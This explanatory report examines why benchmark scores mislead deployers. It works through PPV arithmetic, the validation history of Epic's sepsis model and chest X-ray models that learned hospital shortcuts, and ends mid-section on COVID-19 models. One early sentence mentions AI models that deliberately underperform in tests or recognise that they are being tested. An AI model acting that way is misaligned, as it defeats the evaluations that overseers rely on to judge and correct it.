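# Deploying a model on the strength of a benchmark result: how trusted evaluations have failed in practice

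## What a benchmark score shows and how it comes to decide a deployment

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or cases with a scoring rule. People who build or buy machine-learning models (programs that learn their rules from examples) use benchmarks to compare them. A deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use, usually has a score well before it has any experience of the model at work. For example, a hospital may know that a model ranked past patients well by their risk of deteriorating, but not yet know what will happen when its own nurses receive the model's alerts. The difference between a model's performance in a test and its performance in use is the evaluation-deployment gap.

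In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that for general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots, "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They give three reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability their makers claim they do, for example because a model can use a shortcut to find the right option in a multiple-choice test. A model can also score well but behave badly in use. Language models that researchers tuned to sound warm made errors such as unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than their counterparts, yet scored about as well on benchmarks. Finally, developers cannot test in advance for everything people will do with a general-purpose system.

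The same review discusses models that deliberately underperform in tests or recognise that they are being tested. But the gap between testing and deployment also appears in benign settings, where models do not deliberately behave differently in tests and nobody attacks the system or games the test.

### How a test produces a score

To test a model that predicts or classifies, developers collect cases whose answers they know. The recorded answer, such as whether a scan showed a tumour or a borrower defaulted, is called the label. Developers train the model on some of the cases and hold back the rest for testing, because a flexible model can memorise the answers it was trained on, and a score on those cases would mostly measure memorisation. For each held-out case, the model produces a number, such as a risk of 0.72, and the developers flag every case above a chosen threshold. They then calculate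 the usual measures by comparing the flags with the labels.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its alerts that are correct. This last measure is the one that the person receiving the alerts will notice, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is:

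PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of positive cases. Take a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, and run it on 1,000 cases. In a test set that its developers balanced, half the cases are positive. On a ward where the condition is uncommon, perhaps 3% are.

| | Half of cases positive | 3% of cases positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
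| Positive cases | 500 | 30 |
| Correct alerts | 450 | 27 |
| Missed cases | 50 | 3 |
| False alarms | 50 | 97 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | 90% | 22% |
| Accuracy of flagging nobody | 50% | 97% |

The model is the same in both columns, and so is its accuracy, at 90%. But nine in ten alerts were right in the test, while nearly four in five are wrong on the ward. A rule that flags nobody would have a higher accuracy on the ward, at 97%, but would miss every patient who has the condition. Whether the model is still worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with flagging nobody, it finds 27 more patients but raises 97 false alarms, so it is worth using only if missing a patient is at least 3.6 times as bad as raising a false alarm. A deadly infection easily meets that threshold, but a minor complaint may not.

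Medical papers and vendors often also report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing models because it requires no threshold and does not change merely because positive cases become rarer. But because it leaves out both the threshold and how common cases are, a buyer cannot use it to work out how many alerts the model will produce each day or how many of them will be right. Sensitivity and specificity also vary more between settings than the example suggests. A model will usually do better on both measures with a test set of advanced tumours and healthy people than in a clinic that sees early tumours and harmless lumps, which are harder to tell apart.

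Testing a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, works somewhat differently. Its developers have trained it on a large part of the public internet, and the tester gives it a fixed set of questions or programming tasks. The tester then uses an answer key, a suite of software checks or a grader to decide which outputs are correct. The questions are held out only if the training text did not contain them. If it did, the benchmark is contaminated, and part of the score may again reflect memorized answers.

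How widely any of these scores applies depends on where the held-out cases came from. If developers set aside a random fifth of one hospital's records, the test cases share that hospital's patients, machines and record-keeping habits with the training cases, so the score estimates performance on more patients of the same kind. External validation is a harder test, in which testers run the finished model on data from another place or time. A score's margin of error does not account for differences between sources. With 1,000 test cases and 90% accuracy, it is about two percentage points either way, but that range reflects only chance in which cases the testers drew from their source.

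### The gap as a sum of broken assumptions

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, write the gap as a formula. Let R_B(f) be the performance of a model f on the benchmark and R_D(f) its performance in deployment, on the same scale. The gap is R_D(f) − R_B(f), which is negative when the model does worse in use, and they split it approximately into one term for each assumption that the benchmark makes about deployment:

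R_D(f) − R_B(f) ≈ Σ Γ_a

Here Γ_a is the change in performance that comes from dropping assumption a. If the assumption holds in use, its term is near zero.

As a worked example, Raman and colleagues reanalyse a randomised trial of chatbots as medical assistants for the public. When a doctor gave a complete description in a single message, the language models named the right condition 95% of the time. With single messages written by patients, the figure was 83%, so the wording and content of the queries account for 12 points. It fell another 19 points, to 64%, when the exchange ran over several messages. In the trial itself, where the people using the chatbot had to settle on an answer, it was 34%. They attribute the last 30 points to the step from the model's output to the user's decision.

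The split depends on the order in which the analyst drops the assumptions. In an invented example, the analyst starts with the longer exchanges, keeps the doctors' wording, and finds that this change alone cuts the 95% to 70%. Longer exchanges would then account for 25 points and patients' wording for only 6, though the total would still be 31. The order matters because some wrong answers would occur under either change, and the analyst attributes these to whichever change comes first. Other errors may occur only when both changes are present, and the analyst attributes those to whichever comes second. Raman and colleagues therefore treat the terms as a rough ranking of what to test and warn that the numbers from this one trial may not hold elsewhere. The final 30 points need extra caution because they are a remainder that includes the effect of any cause the earlier steps did not isolate.

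Despite these doubts, the distinction between two kinds of assumption still holds. A tester can check some assumptions by reading the conversations, and a better benchmark can fix those. Others require data on what people did afterwards, which has to come from studies of behaviour or randomised trials. The paper therefore proposes a staged evaluation that works through the assumptions before launch.

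The paper is about chatbots in medicine, but its way of thinking applies to other models. Anyone who reads a test score as a forecast of performance in use takes roughly seven things for granted:

- The population is the same. When the data a model meets in use differ from the data its developers built or tested it on, statisticians speak of distribution shift. The fall in prevalence from 50% to 3% is a simple case. An average can also conceal a group on which the model does badly, and a deployer who serves mostly that group will get the group's result.
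- The inputs are the same, and they are available at the moment of use. Data leakage is the presence in training or test inputs of information that would not be available then. A model that predicts loan defaults will score superbly if one of its inputs is the number of calls from a debt collector, and will be useless on the day somebody applies for a loan.
- The label is right. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its users take it to measure. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, cite a health programme whose model targeted patients' cost to the insurer as a stand-in for their need of care; it enrolled too few Black patients. A model can predict cost accurately and still pick the wrong people.
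- The unit of analysis is right. A test may score single images, single answers or single hours, while the deployer cares about whole patients or whole conversations. If a model checks a healthy patient every hour with a specificity of 99%, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a five-day stay is 70%.
- The users are the same. Testers write complete questions and read the whole answer. Other people leave out symptoms, skim, or switch the alerts off.
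- Errors cost what the scoring rule implies. Accuracy counts a missed tumour and a needless second scan as one mistake each.
- The model leaves the world as it was. A doctor who acts on an alert may prevent the very event that the model predicted, after which the records show a false alarm. Later tests, and later versions of the model, inherit that record.

Data from actual use do not remove the need for these assumptions. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, show this with self-driving cars. California collected reports from manufacturers on how often their test vehicles dropped out of automated mode. These counts are not a reliable safety ranking, because the companies drove different routes in different conditions. Crash reports to the federal road-safety agency don't include mileage, so they can't show whether a fleet had more crashes per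 mile or just drove more miles. One analysis of Waymo's cars did have a mileage figure, 7.14 million miles without a human driver, and could compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Its result applies only to the kinds of roads and conditions that the comparison matched.

### From a score to a decision

A score can reach a deployer by several routes, the simplest of which is the vendor's fact sheet. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe a hypothetical company deciding whether to give an AI coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant solved 89% of a set of programming problems and that engineers closed their tickets 32% faster. The company compares win rates with its existing tool and rolls the assistant out, but no one has asked how it affects the security of the code or the skills of junior staff. Hospitals in the United States received a real fact sheet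 of this kind for a sepsis model from Epic, their records supplier. Mondal and Bhardwaj also collect 28 documented cases, from education to law, in which systems scored well but produced disappointing results. They gathered these cases to illustrate the problem, so the collection is good evidence of how the gap between scores and results arises, but not of how often it does.

Developers of general-purpose models publish their scores in launch posts, and they have many benchmarks to choose from. *Harder Than the Task* (2026), a study of what benchmarks cover, found 166 that at least two of five leading AI labs had reported, excluding exams for humans, leaderboards and internal tests without a public description. Developers of coding models, for instance, often reported a score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair.

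Regulators also use test results. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews a manufacturer's evidence before it clears diagnostic software for sale, and that evidence commonly includes sensitivity and specificity measured on cases from outside the buyer's clinic. For general-purpose models, Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on benchmarks and similar evaluations.

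*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies buying AI models increasingly use external benchmarks, such as the public ranking LM Arena, as an "initial filter". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries in May 2025 and talked to more than two dozen corporate buyers. The buyers said they still had to run their own trials and ask their employees. The firm invests in AI companies and wrote up the survey for founders, so it may make purchasing look more disciplined than it is. Even if its account is accurate, a benchmark score can still do damage, because a model that fails the filter never gets a trial.

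*From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers at the City of Amsterdam about how they select language models. The interviewees struggled to relate leaderboard scores to their own use, and even the technical staff did not know common benchmarks by name. Yet they also said that raw scores would incline them to choose the top-ranked model over others that might do the job equally well and fit the city's values better. Eighteen people in one city government cannot represent deployers in general, but the pattern is plausible because people can easily rank models by a score they don't know how to interpret.

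The best figures on whether deployers check a model themselves come from US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 2024 national survey in which 71% of 2,080 hospitals used predictive models within their electronic records. Of the 1,587 hospitals with such models, 82% had evaluated at least a few of them for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 71% had evaluated all or most. A further 15% of respondents did not know. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported a lower figure from the 2023 survey, in which 61% of 1,696 hospitals had checked their models on their own data. For that year, Chang and colleagues give 80% for at least a few models and 63% for all or most, so the 61% is probably closer to a count of hospitals that had checked all or most of their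 models.

These rates are higher than talk of blind trust in vendors would suggest. But the hospitals reported them themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and about half of the hospitals surveyed did not respond. The question did not cover whether the check came before or after the model went live, how thorough it was, or what the hospital did about the result. Resources seem to matter a good deal. On what appears to be the all-or-most measure, 76% of hospitals that belong to a larger system had checked accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals.

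A smaller survey also suggests that many health systems lack resources for testing. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, summarises answers from executives at 27 health systems, of which 92% test AI products before deployment but only 44% have a dedicated data environment for doing so. Each health system accounts for about four percentage points. The harder question is which assumptions their tests check. Running a model on a hospital's own past records can reveal a different patient population or a missing input, but not how nurses will respond to the model's alerts, because no nurse had received those alerts when the records were made.

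## The Epic sepsis model in US hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to a government estimate cited in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often recognise sepsis late because its common signs, such as fever and a high heart rate, also occur in many other conditions.

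Epic Systems includes a sepsis model in its patient-record software, which it supplies to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. About every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record. When the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, a doctor or nurse receives an alert. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that gives each input, such as a laboratory value or a drug, a fixed weight and converts the weighted total into a risk of sepsis. The penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the formula less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data.

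Epic developed this version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Fierce Healthcare reported that by 2021, 170 Epic customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, were using it. Epic's documentation for customers listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it roughly four times in five.

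### The Michigan validation

Researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at their medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%. The researchers excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened, and found an AUC of 0.63.

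At the medical centre's own alert threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900, of which roughly 840 involved sepsis and 6,100 did not. Another 1,700 stays involved sepsis but had no alert beforehand. Even if staff had evaluated each patient only at the first alert, they would have had to see eight people to find one with sepsis.

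Many of the 840 correct alerts were also of little use, because doctors were already treating the patient. The researchers counted a case as missed by clinicians if the patient had not received antibiotics promptly. The model flagged 183 such patients, which is 7% of those with sepsis and one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

### Doctors' suspicions in the label and the inputs

Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, attributed the difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures to the way Epic built the model. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The labels therefore depended on whether and when clinicians noticed sepsis. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the hospital would probably not bill for it,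 and the patient would be counted as not having sepsis.

A related problem was that version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for version 1's poor results outside Epic's own tests. Suppose a patient has a fever and a score of 3 at 8:00. At 10:00 her doctor suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) and starts antibiotics. The model reads the new entries at 10:15, and the score rises to 8, above the threshold of 6. At 13:00 her test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis.

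An evaluation that counts every score before 13:00 will record the 10:15 alert as a correct warning, almost three hours early. But the doctor who received it had started treatment at 10:00, so an evaluation that stops at that time will record a miss. This resembles data leakage, except that the antibiotics really are in the record when the model runs. By then, the doctor has already made the decision that the alert was meant to prompt.

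The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a later study at the same medical centre that measured how much this matters. The researchers took the scores the model had already given to 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, and calculated the AUC three times, changing only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC |
| --- | --- |
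| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The model and the hospital are the same in every row, so differences between Michigan's patients and those at Epic's development sites can't explain the fall. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 0.47 from the same work for scores from before treatment began. Both 0.53 and 0.47 are close to chance. Part of the fall may reflect a harder task, because a record contains fewer measurements early in a stay, but that is when a hospital wants the warning.

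*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found similar results in Houston. It examined 145,885 visits in 2023 to two county emergency departments, where version 1 was in use with an alert threshold of 6. Only 14.7% of the sepsis cases counted began within six hours after an alert, and the PPV over that period was 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes. The alerts may have affected these results by prompting doctors to order some of the cultures and antibiotics that helped define a case.

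### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before going live with the model. It said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, but doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one, with fewer false alarms.

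This reply is weak on the main point. Michigan's hospital had adopted the threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more sepsis cases, and the model already missed two-thirds of them at 6. Changing the threshold also could not have raised the AUC, which does not depend on it.

Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The number is right, and a model with a poor AUC can still be useful. Whether 38 alerts for each such patient are worthwhile depends on how long it takes to check an alert and how much sooner the patient would have received antibiotics, neither of which can be determined from the Michigan data.

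A better objection concerns the definition of sepsis. In *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Relias Media that the industry generally prefers a different definition from Michigan's. Singh himself said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. Wong and colleagues later ran version 1 in the background at four health systems, using Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that Epic now uses. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the model could reach the range Epic had reported in some hospitals but did hardly better in others than in the 2021 study.

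The mix of patients seems to explain some of this variation. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Version 1 did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. These patients may show many signs of sepsis without having it. The model therefore probably performs better at a small community hospital than the 2021 result from a large referral centre suggests, even though it fell short of Epic's range at Michigan.

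Epic denied that the model was secret, pointing out that administrators at customer hospitals could see its full formula and read about its accuracy. This allowed a hospital with its own analysts to test the model, but was less help to a hospital without any, because researchers outside Epic's customer base could not test it on the hospital's behalf.

### Version 2

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had adopted the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which did not exist when it developed the first model. Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Epic also began to recommend that hospitals train the model on their own data before using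 it, according to documents obtained by STAT (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if an infection is suspected and organ function worsens by at least two points on a standard scale. Hospital records have no field for suspicion, so Wong and colleagues inferred it from a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. The new label is more precise than a billing code, but it still depends on what doctors do, because a patient whose sepsis nobody treats is labeled as not having it.

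Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had adapted the model to their own patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
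| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Share of all these sepsis cases flagged | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 on every measure at every site. At the same sensitivity, version 1 had a positive predictive value of only 0.07 to 0.14. The new AUCs were about as high as the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic's own tests had led customers to expect. Local training probably helped, because the model no longer relied on weights from three other health systems.

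A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's settings. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have flagged fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Sepsis was three times as common at OHSU as at MetroHealth, so OHSU had the higher PPV despite its lower AUC.

The model's scores are unreliable during the first hour if the patient has no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, and Epic advises hospitals to disregard them. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period, as the table shows. But these patients had sepsis too, and the model could not give a usable warning for them. The last row of the table counts them as missed cases by multiplying the 60% sensitivity by the share of cases that remained after the exclusions. By this measure, the model flagged about 42% of the cases at Michigan in time. This figure is still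 slightly too high, because the study also omitted patients who met the criteria before the model had produced any score.

The AUC also depends on which patients a study includes. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to staff. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3. However, two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and most of them are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

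There is fairly reassuring evidence that version 2 no longer depends much on what doctors already suspect. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues found no loss under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff, but a measure of the model's precision rose, which suggests that this cutoff also changed the mix of patients. The fall may therefore be weak evidence that the model relies on doctors' suspicions.

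The model's measured performance still depends considerably on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions. Under Sepsis-3, 5,832 encounters involved sepsis, and the PPV was 11.4% at an alert threshold of 9, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. Under the definition behind Medicare's hospital quality measure, the number of cases fell to 2,366 and the PPV to 6.8%, but the AUC rose to 0.94. Under a third definition, which the government uses for disease surveillance, the AUC was 0.85 and the PPV 5.9%. The PPVs are not strictly comparable because the alert threshold was not the same for all three definitions. A vendor could honestly report quite different figures for the same model, and a hospital that wants to improve its Medicare measure needs the figure for Medicare's definition.

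Many hospitals have not switched to version 2, the better model. Epic reported in May 2025 that 125 organisations were running version 1 and 78 were running version 2. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had version 2, while more than 100 organisations still had version 1. That was about three years after version 2 was released and four years after the Michigan study.

### Counting patients and counting predictions

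Most of the figures so far count patients or hospital stays. These studies take one score for each patient, usually the highest, and check whether the patient developed sepsis. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse has to respond to alerts as they arrive. A prediction-level analysis therefore checks whether each score was followed by sepsis within a set time, such as eight hours.

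An invented ward with four patients shows how much the two methods' results can differ. The model scores each patient every eight hours and raises an alert if the score is 25 or higher.

| Patient | Scores | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40, 33, 12, 10, 28 | Sepsis four hours after the last score |
| B | 10, 8 | Home without sepsis |
| C | 9, 12 | Home without sepsis |
| D | 15, 27, 20, 18, 16 | Home without sepsis |

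At the patient level, the analyst compares A's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis (28) with the other three patients' highest scores (10, 12 and 27). A ranks above all three, so the AUC is a perfect 1. The model flagged A and D, so the PPV is 50%.

At the prediction level there are 14 scores, and only one of them, A's 28, was followed by sepsis within eight hours. That score is higher than 11 of the other 13, which gives an AUC of 0.85. Four scores led to alerts, and one alert was correct, so the PPV is 25%. A's early scores of 40 and 33, which were left out of the patient-level analysis, count as false alarms here.

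*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to version 2 at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The data covered 31,951 hospitalisations in the late summer and autumn of 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. Staff did not see the scores, and the hospitals used Epic's general version without local training. At the patient level, the AUC was 0.86 and the PPV at a threshold of 25 was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. At the prediction level, the AUC was 0.62 and the PPV at the same threshold was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

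Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method overstates the model's performance. It discards false alerts that a patient with sepsis received before the last eight hours. It also gives most patients without sepsis little time to set off a false alert, because their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis. But the method can also understate performance. For a patient without sepsis who stays for two weeks, it uses the highest of more than a thousand scores, which makes a false alert more likely.

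Other studies of version 2 found a smaller drop. Wong and colleagues report prediction-level AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Local training may account for part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours and then averaged the results. Pooling scores from all hours instead can raise the AUC if the model gives high scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis occurs. The figure of 0.62 is probably at the low end of what a hospital should expect.

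The alert burden is heavy in all three studies. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues examined, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours, or four to eight to find one over the whole stay. At Mass General Brigham, with the threshold of 9, the alerts would have covered 21% of encounters, or about 250 a day across nine hospitals. Fewer than 30 of those would have involved sepsis.

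Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to interrupt staff less often. Tuttle and colleagues simulated a rule under which each alert silences the next eight hours of alerts, and the AUC fell to 0.53. They explain that patients who later develop sepsis often have an early false alert, and the rule then silences the later, correct one. But this calculation leaves out any benefit from the first alert. If a nurse responds to it by watching the patient more closely, 0.53 understates the muted system's value.

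Neither method can establish the model's clinical value. Both count an alert as a success if sepsis follows, even if the doctor already knew, and as a failure if the patient is deteriorating for another reason and benefits from a visit. A prediction-level analysis may even count a useful warning as an error because it came nine hours ahead instead of eight. To find out whether the alerts help, researchers have to compare patients' outcomes with and without them.

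### Evidence on patient outcomes

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of version 1 in MetroHealth's emergency department between August and December 2019. The trial had 598 patients, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Clinicians received the model's alerts for 285 of them, while the system recorded alerts for the other 313 without sending them. The alerts also went to a pharmacist, who could help choose and prepare the drugs. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital.

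The Epic sepsis model ranked patients poorly in Michigan but was part of a system that helped patients in Cleveland. Relias Media's interviews with both research teams help explain the difference. MetroHealth used the model only in the emergency department, sent one alert per patient and gave the pharmacist some discretion. The median time to antibiotics there had been three hours, which left room for improvement. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the trial, credited the care team, which had done better with the model than without it. The trial tested the alerts and the pharmacist together, so it can't separate their effects, and a hospital that switches on the alerts alone should not expect the same result.

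After the 2024 Michigan study, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*) that the model had got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner and cut the odds of death from sepsis by 44%. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) has a matching figure for deaths, from a comparison of one hospital before and after it introduced the score. Cull and colleagues called their study "hypothesis generating" and asked for a more rigorous design.

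Dutta and colleagues explain why the 44% may be too high. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and a hospital that pays more attention to sepsis will record more mild cases. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded patients die in the first year. In the second year, staff also record 50 milder cases they would previously have overlooked, and one of those patients dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14% and the odds of death fall by 35%, although no fewer people died.

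*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pools 18 studies of many kinds of alert systems. Across these studies, the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. This makes it more plausible that Epic's model can help, but it is little evidence of that model's particular effect.

A more recent study of the Epic model, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), reports a large effect. It covers 101,138 inpatient encounters in one health system, 14,254 of them from the four months after clinicians began to see the scores in August 2024. Inpatient mortality in those months was 1.21%. The researchers had trained a statistical model on earlier patients to estimate outcomes without the alerts, and it predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted.

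To account for the whole difference in mortality, the alerts would have had to prevent a third of all deaths in the hospital. Only about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, so if the benefit came through better sepsis care, that would mean preventing nearly all of those deaths. Other changes between the two periods probably explain much of the difference. For example, the later period ran from late August to late December, which left out most of the winter. A randomised trial of version 2 would avoid this problem, because patients with and without alerts would be in the hospital at the same time.

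## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score partly reflected what a doctor already suspected. A model that reads X-rays receives only an image, but that image also carries traces of how staff took it, such as the make of the scanner, the patient's posture and the small metal letter that marks left or right. If these traces correlate with a disease in the test data, a model can score well by using them. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the test data but has no stable link to the disease.

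### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested how well pneumonia models work at hospitals they were not trained on. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. The models were convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model that learns visual patterns from labelled examples. The table gives each model's AUC on images that were not used to train it.

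| Source of training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital separately. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, would therefore also score well on the pooled test. In about 73% of pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In about 25%, both come from the same hospital and the rule ranks them at random.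 In the remaining 2% it is wrong. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 plus half of 0.25, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861, higher than any of their models achieved within a single hospital.

An image model can use this rule because the images reveal where they come from. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal markers helped but were not necessary. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, each of about 36 regions in a typical image was enough on its own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

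To test whether the pneumonia models exploited this, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia overall, but the rate at each hospital varied between sets. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The imbalance raised the score a developer would have reported but did not improve the model's performance elsewhere.

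Whether the lopsided data made the model worse elsewhere is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the margins of error around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. With so few cases, the smaller drops in Indiana for the two models trained on a single hospital's images could also be due to chance. The model trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, so pooling the data may even have helped, although a buyer who expected 0.931 there would have been badly misled.

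Training and testing in one hospital may not solve the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% compared with 33%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

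### COVID-19 models trained on borrowed images

Zech and colleagues simulated a screening task, and no patient's care depended on their models. Two years later, the pandemic created real demand for models that could detect COVID-19 from X-rays. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so many developers took positive images from one source and negative images from another.

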